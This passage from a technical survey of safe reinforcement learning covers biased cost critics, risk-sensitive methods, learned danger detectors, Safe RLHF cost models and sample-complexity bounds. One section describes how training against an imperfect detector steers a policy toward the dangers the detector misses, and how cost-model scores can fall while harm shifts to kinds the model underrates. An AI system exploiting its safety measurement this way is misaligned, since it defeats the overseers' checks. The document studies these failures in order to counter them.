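Gao and colleagues' remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near places where the robot has recently been unsafe. The algorithm stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed into shorter lists of numbers to save computing time. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates

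extra cost = √(sum of ξ / (l² + ξ)),

where l is the distance between the new state and a stored one, and ξ is 0.001. A stored state that matches exactly adds 1 to the sum, while one at a distance of 0.1 adds only 0.09. The algorithm rescales the result, multiplies it by a weight, β, and adds it to the critic's target.

The weight β increases when the critic's predictions are below the costs observed in recent episodes and decreases when they are above them. It also shrinks towards zero during training, which makes it possible to prove that the estimates converge to the true costs. The proof assumes a finite problem in which the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action and visits each one infinitely often, so it does not cover neural networks.

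Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, using a cost limit of 25, six seeds and 10 million training steps. MICE exceeded the cost limit much less during training than the PID Lagrangian and other methods, and its reward was similar or better. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout. The critic's error came close to zero, which supports the explanation that better estimates caused the improvement.

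A further experiment suggests that the extra cost has to be larger in more dangerous situations. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the policy violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the prediction equally for safe and dangerous aisles, so it does not steer the policy toward the safe ones.

The main weakness of MICE is that the robot has to get into danger before the memory can help. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe states is too expensive in driving, and suggest filling the memory from existing records. Their experiments used exact costs from the simulator. For noisy costs, they propose storing states with a high expected future cost. However, if the critic supplied that expectation, the memory would leave out states whose future cost the critic underestimates.

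### Several critics

Another remedy is to train several critics and favour the higher predictions. The simplest version takes the higher of two. In the obstacle example, if the two critics' errors are independent, the higher prediction for each side has a three in four chance of being 12. The expected value for the side that the robot picks then rises from 9 to 10.25, and the estimate settles at 12.25 after repeated refitting, above the true cost of 10. If the two critics make identical errors, adding the second does not change the estimate.

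Real critics fall between these extremes because they learn from the same data. When Gao and colleagues added a second critic to the PID Lagrangian method, the underestimation decreased but did not disappear. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two networks.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to a safety filter with four cost critics. Each training target uses the higher prediction from two critics drawn at random. A quarter of the time, the same critic is drawn twice, so the target relies on a single prediction and the method gives no protection. The task with the largest prediction errors was also the one where the filter made the robot behave more cautiously.

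Wu and colleagues combine all the critics into an upper confidence bound:

predicted cost = mean + k × standard deviation.

The critics train on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. If four of them predict 8, 9, 11 and 12, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. With k = 2, the algorithm adds two standard deviations to the mean and treats the cost as 13.2. This margin grows with the spread of the predictions, so the policy loses less reward than it would with a uniform safety margin.

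The choice of k still matters. At k = 0, the policy broke the limit much more often, and on two button-pressing tasks it never learned to stay within the limit. A large k reduced reward. Using more critics generally lowered the cost, most clearly on a harder task, but each critic requires more computation.

Wu and colleagues' full method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), is designed to recover some of the lost reward by shrinking the margin during training. It adds a squared penalty similar to the one in ALaM. This penalty keeps the policy from swinging back and forth around the limit, so new data come mostly from the same region. The critics' predictions there then converge, and the standard deviation falls. With the penalty, a k of 0.5 produced fewer violations than a much larger k without it.

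CAL was also tested on a real advertising platform, where a policy placed bids for 47,244 advertisers and had to achieve a target return for each. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL had a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. This is useful evidence from outside a simulator, but a violation rate near 17% would be unacceptable for a limit on contact with people.

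### Predicting the worst cases

An upper confidence bound allows for errors in the critics, but it still estimates an average. A distributional critic predicts how the cost varies between episodes by outputting a set of quantiles, such as the cost that 50%, 90% or 99% of outcomes stay below. Training for the 90% quantile penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the output up until nine outcomes in ten lie below it.

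The algorithm can then limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. In the earlier example, where one episode in ten had a cost of 200 and the average still met the limit of 25, the CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 200, eight times the limit. At ε = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average.

Rare outcomes are also the hardest to predict. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) prove in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that the error in CVaR, the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes, is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles. If δ is 2, the bound is 4 for the worst quarter of outcomes and 20 for the worst hundredth, compared with a customary limit of 25.

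The SL-SAC algorithm sets the Lagrange multiplier from the CVaR of actual costs in recent episodes, without using the critic. The penalty therefore rises after bad episodes even if the critic failed to predict them. An earlier method, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), uses the critic's estimate for this step. SL-SAC still uses the critic to choose between actions.

Keswani and colleagues compared six methods on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. SL-SAC kept its average cost within the limit on all ten and had the lowest or joint lowest cost on seven. It did less well on navigation, and on Point Circle a plain Lagrangian version of TD3 earned more reward (69.6 against 46.7) at a lower cost (4.0 against 19.2). In a driving simulator with a cost limit of 0.1, none of the methods met the limit, which Keswani and colleagues attribute to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

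Assuming the wrong shape for the cost distribution can also cause errors. One version of WCSAC fits a bell curve, which Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found matched the high end of simulated costs poorly. Their method, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme events, to the costs above a threshold. This model fitted their data better than a bell curve. However, the theory behind it applies to very high thresholds, and EVO sets the threshold at the average cost, so the theory only loosely supports this use.

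### Too few failures to learn from

All of these remedies need examples of harm. Costs are sparse when most steps have a cost of zero, for example when only contact with an obstacle counts. If one step in 1,000 has a nonzero cost, a training batch of 256 steps contains no costly step about 77% of the time. Most updates then use only zero costs and the critic's own predictions.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tried to separate this problem from the risks of exploration. Their method, COX-Q, combines several distributional critics with a rule that limits the cost of exploratory actions. The rule clearly reduced costs during training on running tasks, where every step above the speed limit has a cost, but made little difference on navigation tasks, where costs are sparse. On the navigation tasks, the critics underestimated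 cost early in training, and the policy exceeded its cost limit in both training and tests. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main obstacle when costs are sparse.

Disagreement between critics is a poor warning when the training data contain no collisions, because all the critics may predict zero. On a button-pressing task with sparse costs, CAL's upper confidence bound did not overestimate the cost early in training, when caution would have helped most. Li and colleagues warn that COX-Q's way of mixing its critics' predictions may hide disagreement about unfamiliar states.

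COX-Q normally discards the lowest cost quantiles to counter underestimation. On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues kept all the quantiles because discarding too many can slow learning when costs are sparse. They used an upper estimate of CVaR instead. The bias eventually approached zero, but only after the early violations.

EVO makes more use of failures by replaying them more often during training. It also reuses high-cost samples from earlier policies, weighted by how likely the current policy is to take the same action. Li and colleagues suggest similar forms of replay for COX-Q. However, replay cannot supply examples of a failure that has never happened. Assigning a cost to near misses would give the critic more to learn from, but a person or another model would first have to define a near miss.

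### Timid policies

Deliberately raising predictions of harm can make a policy too cautious to complete its task. Overestimates are also harder to correct than underestimates. A robot whose critic overestimates the danger in an aisle stays out, so it never collects the data that would show the aisle to be safe. When the critic underestimates the danger, the robot goes in and the resulting harm provides data that correct the prediction, though a worker may be hurt.

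McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a policy can get stuck this way in a small maze with a cost limit of 5. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, and the long route always costs 4. With a guard present 15% of the time, the short route costs 4.7 on average, so a method that limits the average will take it. A method that limits the worst 5% of outcomes should take the long route. WCSAC learned to do so in only 60% of runs, and in 30% when the guard was present 10% of the time. In the failed runs, it got stuck without reaching the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to WCSAC overestimating the cost of the long route.

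Their alternative, ORAC, uses different estimates for exploring and for the final policy. While collecting data, it favours actions that could plausibly earn a high reward and cause little harm. The final policy still has to limit the worst outcomes. ORAC found the long route in 100% of runs in the first setting and 80% in the second. It does not guarantee safety during exploration, so it suits a simulator better than a working warehouse.

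The amount of reward lost to caution varies widely between tasks. On Point Goal with a cost limit of 10, an ordinary Lagrangian method earned a reward of 35.1 at an average cost of 15.5. WCSAC, set to limit the worst quarter of outcomes, gave up little reward, earning 32.1, and cut the cost to 3.9. In a simulation of a building's energy supply, the ordinary method exceeded the cost limit to score −606, while WCSAC scored −1,418 and ORAC scored −1,299. Keswani and colleagues saw no clear loss of reward when they tightened ε from 1 to 0.2. When a method learns from recorded data, too much pessimism can greatly reduce reward. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which one very cautious method had no cost on a running task but earned less reward than the worst episode in the records.

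Optimistic exploration does not reliably prevent timidity either. Li and colleagues combined ORAC's exploration with the same type of critics as COX-Q and tested both methods on 2,000 simulated drives per scenario. When overtaking on a two-lane highway, the car with ORAC's exploration ran out of time in 887 drives and collided in 97. The car with COX-Q never ran out of time and collided in 99 drives, or about 5%. The car with ORAC's exploration therefore failed to finish nearly half its drives but collided almost as often as the one with COX-Q. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

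## Learning what counts as unsafe

A warehouse robot's cameras and other sensors have to be used to judge whether it has just done something unsafe, because no simulator supplies the cost of each step. Developers usually train a model to make this judgement, using labelled images, recordings of skilled people at work or human comparisons of outcomes. Any mistakes the model makes become errors in the recorded cost.

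### Rare dangers and false alarms

Dangerous states are rare in most working systems, so even an accurate detector is hard to use because most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a robot can be in 1,000,000 states, of which 100 are dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous states but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It flags 99 dangerous states and 9,999 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 102 is real.

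If the robot visits every state equally often, an episode of 1,000 steps contains about ten alarms and 0.1 dangerous steps, so almost all the measured cost comes from safe states. The policy already meets the customary cost limit of 25 without learning anything. A limit of zero would make it avoid 9,999 safe states along with 99 dangerous ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

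Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This detector is right in 99% of states, but one that never raises an alarm would be right in 99.99%.

### Recognising failures in camera images

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from an open bag, are obvious in a picture but hard to define by positions and speeds. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter for such failures in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter relies on a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and predicts the next z for any action. The researchers trained on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without spills and 150 of lifts with spills. They labelled the images of spills by hand.

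They then trained a classifier, ℓ(z), to give safe images a positive score and failures a negative one. Its loss is

average over safe images of max(0, m − ℓ(z)) + average over failure images of max(0, m + ℓ(z)),

where m is a margin. With m = 0.5, a failure image with a score of −0.8 adds nothing to the second average, while one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.7. Because each group has its own average, 100 failure images carry as much weight as 10,000 safe ones. The classifier therefore cannot ignore rare failures, but a false alarm on one safe image counts for only a hundredth as much as a missed failure.

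A classifier that recognises a spill is too late to prevent it. The filter also needs a value function,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the lowest score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible from now on, so a negative V means that failure is already unavoidable. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier flagged step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. V flagged step 14, when they began to tip.

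Before each action, the filter checks V for the predicted next state. If V is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter switches to a backup policy, a controller designed only to keep the system safe. Both V and the backup policy learn entirely from the world model's predictions, so training them causes no further spills on the real robot.

On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues paired the filter with a policy they had deliberately taught badly. The filter reduced the number of runs with spills from 11 of 15 to 4, and three of those four lost a single sweet. It did not hinder a well-taught policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter. These samples are small, but in a simulation with 50 runs per method, violations also fell, from 36% to 20%, and safe completions rose from 64% to 80%. A filter that used a cost critic on the same world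 model had 22% violations at its strict setting and left 70% of runs unfinished.

The arm's filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours. It failed on two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and moved differently from anything in the training data.

Better labels do not help if the sensors cannot detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A thermal camera supplied the labels. A filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used thermal images lifted it every time. A third version learned to predict thermal images from colour ones during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera, though often earlier than necessary.

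Overall accuracy was misleading here too. A simple classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but its average accuracy across the safe and overheated groups was only 63%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Recordings of careful people at work can replace labels. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that an expert earns as much of a known reward as possible within unknown limits. If the expert did not take a route that would have earned more, the method infers that the route breaks a limit.

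*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this idea to build a safety filter. The procedure alternates between two steps. One trains a policy to maximise reward under the current guess at the constraint. The other chooses the cost function c that best separates the policy from the expert, by maximising

J_c(policy) − J_c(expert),

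where J_c is the expected total of c along each one's path.

Suppose forklift drivers always go round a loading bay, although crossing it would be quicker, because one of the ten floor squares on the way across is dangerous. The first learned policy has no constraint yet, so it crosses. If c can be 0 or 1 on each square, marking all ten gives a difference of 10 between the policy's total and the drivers' total, while marking only the dangerous square gives a difference of 1. The procedure therefore marks all ten, and the next policy goes round. Nine of the marked squares are safe, and recordings of other jobs in which drivers cross them would remove the incorrect marks.

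Missed dangers are harder to correct. If neither the drivers nor the learned policy has a reason to enter a dangerous area, the data contain no evidence about it, and the robot has no warning when a new job leads there. The method also depends on the drivers' judgement, because the robot learns a limit that does not exist if they take a longer route out of habit, and learns to accept any risks they take.

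Learning constraints from demonstrations can also require many of them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that aims to reduce the number needed by choosing which demonstrations to request next. The paper tests it on a simulated wheeled robot, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a real seven-jointed arm. The algorithm needs no examples of violations, which is a clear advantage where a violation could injure someone. However, 12 variables are far fewer than the pixel values in a camera image.

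### Human judgements of harmful text

For language models, no sensor or formula measures harm, so developers ask people to judge it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, and *Safe RLHF* (2023) adapted it to the constrained setting. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. People judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harmlessness judgements.

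*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the cost model's loss. Each training example has two responses to one prompt, a judgement of which is more harmful, and a label of safe or unsafe for each. The loss is

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂),

where c₁ is the score of the more harmful response, c₂ is the score of the other, and s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are 2 and −1, and people labelled the first response unsafe and the second safe, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. The first term teaches the model to rank responses. The other two fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Without them, adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, and a cost limit would have no meaning.

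The language model then trains with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, plus a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A limit on the average score hides even more harm here than for a robot, because very harmless answers have negative scores that cancel out the positive scores of harmful answers. If 95 responses score −2 and 5 score 10, the average is −1.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

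Later methods address this weakness or simplify the training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) requires the constraint to hold with high confidence, RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average, and SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. Even a strict guarantee about the cost score provides little assurance about harm that the cost model fails to recognise.

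The same dependence weakens some of the evidence that such training works. *BeaverTails* (2023) found that responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, had clearly lower costs after Safe RLHF training, but the cost model that scored them was also used in the training. The scores could have fallen because the responses became less harmful, or because they shifted towards kinds of harm that the cost model underrates. New human ratings could distinguish between these explanations.

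### SafeVLA: exact costs for a large robot model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Lagrangian method to train one to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. The simulator checks hand-written rules and assigns a cost of 1 to each violation. The rules cover collisions in tight corners, collisions with objects that have moved out of view, damage to fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

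The cost limit was 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a version of the training that rewards only task success. On the object-finding task, the average cost per episode fell from 12.36 to 1.85, while the success rate rose from 82.2% to 86.5%. Zhang and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 83.58% across three tasks. Training in simple one-room scenes without the built-in hazards gave a cost of 5.01 on the object-finding task, so exposure to varied dangers accounted for much of the benefit. The team also demonstrated the trained policy on a real robot, without measured results.

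The constrained policy was tested on five new rules to check whether it had learned only to satisfy the five written ones. GPT-4 proposed the new rules, which included rules against knocking objects over and getting stuck in doorways. Under them, FLaRe had a cost of 11.14 and the constrained policy had a cost of 0.53. These results are weaker evidence of generalization than they appear, because the original rules already covered between 95% and 100% of the violations of each new rule.

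In scenes where the task was impossible, the constrained policy had a cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, and it often stopped moving after a short search. Stopping is sensible in those scenes, but it would be a failure if the task were possible. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which retests the SafeVLA models, therefore reports task success and episode length alongside cost.

Newer methods replace the simulator's rules with learned signals. *ShieldVLA* (2026) takes its safety scores from a vision-language model that grades scenes against a rubric, so nobody has to label safety costs by hand. Across five benchmarks, it reports 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot model inside a video world model that also predicts the risk of collision. These methods could extend constrained training to places without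 an exact simulator, but they also expose the policy to errors in the learned signals.

### How training finds the missed states

The detector in the earlier example missed one dangerous state in 100. Suppose that state is a gap where a worker often stands, between a shelf and a packing bench. Driving through the gap saves time, so each trip earns extra reward, and it has no measured cost. The other 99 dangerous states have a measured cost, so the policy learns to avoid them. Before training, 99% of the robot's visits to dangerous states set off an alarm. After training, the gap is the only dangerous state the robot still visits, so none of its dangerous visits sets off an alarm.

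Training favours low measured cost whatever the reason for it, so this can happen without the robot intending to deceive. The Lagrange multiplier does not prevent this because it also responds only to measured cost. The remedies for a biased cost critic do not help either, because they compare the critic's predictions with recorded costs, and here the recorded costs are wrong.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025). In one example, a simulated car entered a dangerous region that was absent from the training data, and the world model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. In a task of pulling a block from a stack, the backup policy of the 2025 latent filter chose the actions with the highest predicted safety, including some unfamiliar ones that the model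 wrongly scored as safe.

This shows that optimisation can favour behaviour that a detector wrongly rates as safe. However, the policy was trained to maximise predicted safety rather than task reward, and the experiment did not count how often training increased visits to unsafe states that the detector missed. It remains uncertain how large the effect would be for an ordinary policy trained under a cost limit.

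### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Seo and colleagues address this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. A situation counts as unsafe if the disagreement exceeds a threshold, even if the classifier's score is high. They set the threshold from recordings of familiar situations, which requires no extra labels. They tested the filter on the block-pulling task from 1,000 random starting positions.

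| Filter | Failed | Finished safely | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 72% | 8% | 37.7% |

The new filter cut failures by a third compared with the old one, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. A variant that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, and ran out of time in 28% of runs.

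But the networks, like several cost critics, can agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. As the error grows, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. It steered the car away in time. This approach works only if the predictions go visibly wrong before the danger arrives, which may not happen when a worker steps out from behind a shelf.

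### Calibrated thresholds

A designer can set a detector's threshold by choosing what share of dangers it may miss. Conformal calibration takes the scores of unsafe examples kept out of training and picks the threshold at which only that share would pass as safe. Kim and colleagues tried this with a robot that tilted an opaque bottle, which could be empty or full of rice. They calibrated on 50 spills, aiming to miss about 12%. The filter then allowed a spill in 14% of runs with a full bottle, but it blocked 82% of harmless pours with an empty one. Adding a touch sensor to the robot's finger cut the share of harmless pours blocked to 40% at the same spill rate, because it gave the filter information about the bottle's contents.

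Stricter thresholds cause more false stops. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this trade-off in a simulated maze where a ball has to avoid the walls and a movable block. It compares a classifier that uses the world model's latent state with one that has its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels.

| Share of dangers the filter may miss | Safe actions refused, world model's latent state | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
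|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |

The world model had dropped the block from its latent state. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block changed whether the same action was safe, and the filter that used this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. It still missed about 2% of dangers overall, as intended, but it missed 15% of those caused by the block. A filter can therefore meet an overall guarantee while often missing one kind of danger. The filter that used the separate encoder missed 3% of the block dangers. The ball reached 72% of its goals with this filter, the same as with no filter, compared with 39% with the latent-state filter. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model.

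Calibration also assumes that future dangers resemble those in the calibration set. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending this to a planner's actions for future work. A policy trained against the detector breaks the assumption most severely, because training moves the policy towards the dangers that the detector rates safest.

Labeling can also take a lot of work. Guaranteeing a miss rate of α takes at least 1/α − 1 dangerous examples, which is 49 for 2% and 499 for 0.2%. If one state in 10,000 is dangerous, people would have to label about five million randomly chosen states to find 499. Staging failures, as Kim and colleagues did with the rice, takes much less work, but staged failures may differ from those that occur in real use.

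### Fresh labels on the policy's own behaviour

The most direct remedy when a policy exploits the detector is to label what the trained policy does, retrain the detector and repeat. *Safe RLHF* ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, people also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.

A detector's errors are easier to find this way when the policy exploits them, because it keeps returning to them. In the earlier example, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 0.1% chance of including the missed one. If the trained robot drives through the gap 500 times in a shift of 288,000 decisions, 1,000 random moments from that shift have about an 82% chance of including at least one of those passes. Reviewers must also sample moments without alarms, because checking only the alarms would never reveal the gap.

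Labeling a thousand examples per round is practical, and reviewers can clear false alarms at the same time. The bigger problem is that the robot has to behave dangerously before anyone can label the behavior, so the early rounds belong in a simulator or an empty warehouse. Retraining can also move the policy to another unsafe state that has gone undetected, so one round is not enough.

Software can do part of the work. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could label images, as ShieldVLA's now do. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new danger with an example image while the robot is running, without retraining the filter. With either method, people still need to check a sample, because an automatic labeller that misses the worker in the gap will miss the worker in every round.

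## How much experience safe learning needs

Cost critics, danger detectors and Lagrange multipliers all learn from what the robot does, so training a safe policy takes time on the robot. For small, fully specified problems, theory gives the amount of experience needed in the worst case. That amount depends heavily on whether the finished policy may slightly exceed its cost limit and, if not, on how far below the limit a policy can keep its cost.

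### The price of a strict limit

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied a problem with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so their totals for an episode lie between 0 and H. The learner has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best that the cost limit allows. If the policy may also exceed the limit by up to ε, learning takes on the order of

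SAH³/ε² episodes,

the same as for a problem with no cost limit at all. If the final policy has to meet the limit exactly, learning takes on the order of

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

Here ζ is the slack, the distance between the cost limit and the expected cost of the safest available policy. With a limit of 25, ζ is 10 if the safest policy has an expected cost of 15, and 1 if it has an expected cost of 24. The strict bound is H²/ζ² times the tolerant one. For episodes of H = 100 steps, this ratio is 100 at ζ = 10 and 10,000 at ζ = 1.

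A narrow margin ζ increases the experience needed because the learner can only estimate expected cost. To be confident of meeting the limit d, it must aim for a lower limit, d − Δ, where Δ covers the error in the estimate. Aiming lower gives up some reward. One way to reduce expected cost by Δ is to run the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best policy in the rest. Each episode with the safest policy can lose up to H in reward, so the average loss is at most HΔ/ζ.

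Liu and colleagues set Δ to ζε/(2H), which limits this loss to ε/2. At H = 100 and ε = 1, Δ is 0.05 when ζ is 10 and 0.005 when ζ is 1. With the smaller ζ, the learner has to estimate cost ten times as precisely, which takes 100 times as many episodes because errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves a matching lower bound for discounted problems, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H, so a better algorithm would not remove this requirement. The bound holds even when the learner can use a simulator to try any action in any state. A real robot must reach a state before it can try anything there, so the bound applies to it too.

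This theory does not cover the warehouse robot's limit of zero on contact with people. Cost cannot go below zero, so the slack ζ is 0 and the strict formula gives no finite number. A limit just above zero helps little. Limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per episode keeps the chance of any violation to 1%, but leaves a slack of at most 0.01. With episodes of 1,000 steps, H²/ζ² is at least ten billion.

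### What the bounds leave out

The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors but still give a sense of scale. Suppose a warehouse floor has 1,000 cells and the robot can make four moves in each. With H = 100 and ε = 10, the tolerant bound is 40 million episodes, or 4 billion steps. At 20 steps per second, that is more than six years of driving. With ζ = 10, the strict bound works out to more than 600 years.

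These are worst-case figures for a learner that treats every cell as unrelated. On a real floor, braking works much the same way in neighbouring cells, and a neural network can use that similarity to learn faster. Liu and colleagues leave neural networks and other approximations to future work, so their bounds do not predict how long a neural network policy would take to train.

"Strict" also describes only the policy returned at the end, so the algorithm can violate the limit during learning. For each episode, the returned policy picks at random from all the policies run during learning, including the early ones, and it meets the limit only on average over that choice. An operator could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still run a bad early policy for an episode.

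The strict algorithm also requires the value of ζ, which an operator would rarely know. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two using on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) extra samples. This is at most the same order as the number of samples the main task needs, but it too grows as ζ shrinks.

Most machines have several limits. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator-based analysis to this case. Its bound on the experience needed grows in proportion to the number of limits if small violations are acceptable, and with the cube of that number if they are not. Five limits therefore make the bound 5 or 125 times as large as one limit does. The paper did not prove that the cube is unavoidable, so a better analysis might reduce it.

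### Benchmark budgets in machine time

Neural-network methods learn from far fewer steps than the worst-case formulas suggest, but the usual benchmark training runs would still take a long time on a physical machine. At 20 steps per second, 20 million steps take about 11.6 days of continuous operation. The table applies the same rate to training runs from the experiments described earlier. The last column assumes that 25 of every 1,000 steps are unsafe, which is the customary limit.

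| Training run | Steps | Time at 20 steps per second | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, simpler robots | 10 million | 5.8 days | 250,000 |
| SB-TRPO comparison | 20 million | 11.6 days | 500,000 |
| Comparison of Lagrangian methods | 35 million | 20.3 days | 875,000 |
| Safety Gym, Doggo | 100 million | 57.9 days | 2.5 million |

These times leave out charging, repairs and resets. Twenty million steps make 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and if a person needs 30 seconds to put the robot back at the start, resets add almost seven days. Ten robots sharing the work could finish in a tenth of the time, but the total number of unsafe steps would stay the same.

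Each row also covers only one run. All 2,480 runs in the comparison of Lagrangian methods would take one robot nearly 138 years, so developers can do that kind of tuning only in simulators or on recorded data. The methods below are meant to make the remaining work on the real machine short and safe enough to carry out.

### Cautious exploration with a learned model

A learner can stay safe from its first episode only if somebody already knows a safe way to act. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies that meet the safety constraint, which could come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The algorithm then learns a model of how the system responds to actions and tracks how uncertain the model's predictions are.

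Before running a new policy, ActSafe predicts its safety cost under every model that fits the data so far, and accepts the policy only if the highest prediction is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and five plausible models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 20 and 28. ActSafe rejects the policy because of the 28, even though the average prediction is 18.6. If more data narrow the predictions to between 17 and 21, ActSafe can run it.

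To collect data, ActSafe runs whichever accepted policy leads to the situations where the models' predictions are most uncertain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising reward. A learner that maximised reward from the start could get stuck. If the warehouse robot is known to be safe only at low speed, slow deliveries earn steady reward, so it has no incentive to test its brakes and never learns that it could safely drive faster.

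A proof by As and colleagues shows that, with high probability, every policy the idealised algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes that small changes in state or action have limited effects on cost and on the next state, and that the system belongs to a known class of smooth functions. The guarantee covers only expected cost, not the cost of each episode. The bound on the exploration needed rises with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

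In simulation, the version of ActSafe closest to the theory stayed within the safety limits during ten episodes of exploration on each of two tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction violated the limits. However, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less cautious methods.

For control from camera images, ActSafe uses neural networks, and the proof no longer applies. These networks start with no data about the system, so As and colleagues allowed 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations carried no penalty. On simulated Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe then exceeded the safety limit much less than the methods they compared it with, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, another method that uses a learned model.

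The warm-up would take a real robot about 2.8 hours at 20 steps per second. It made up less than 5% of the data, so a full run took more than 4 million steps, which would take the robot at least 2.3 days. This is much shorter than 11.6 days, but the robot would have accidents early in training, so it would need a safe place for the warm-up, preferably an empty building.

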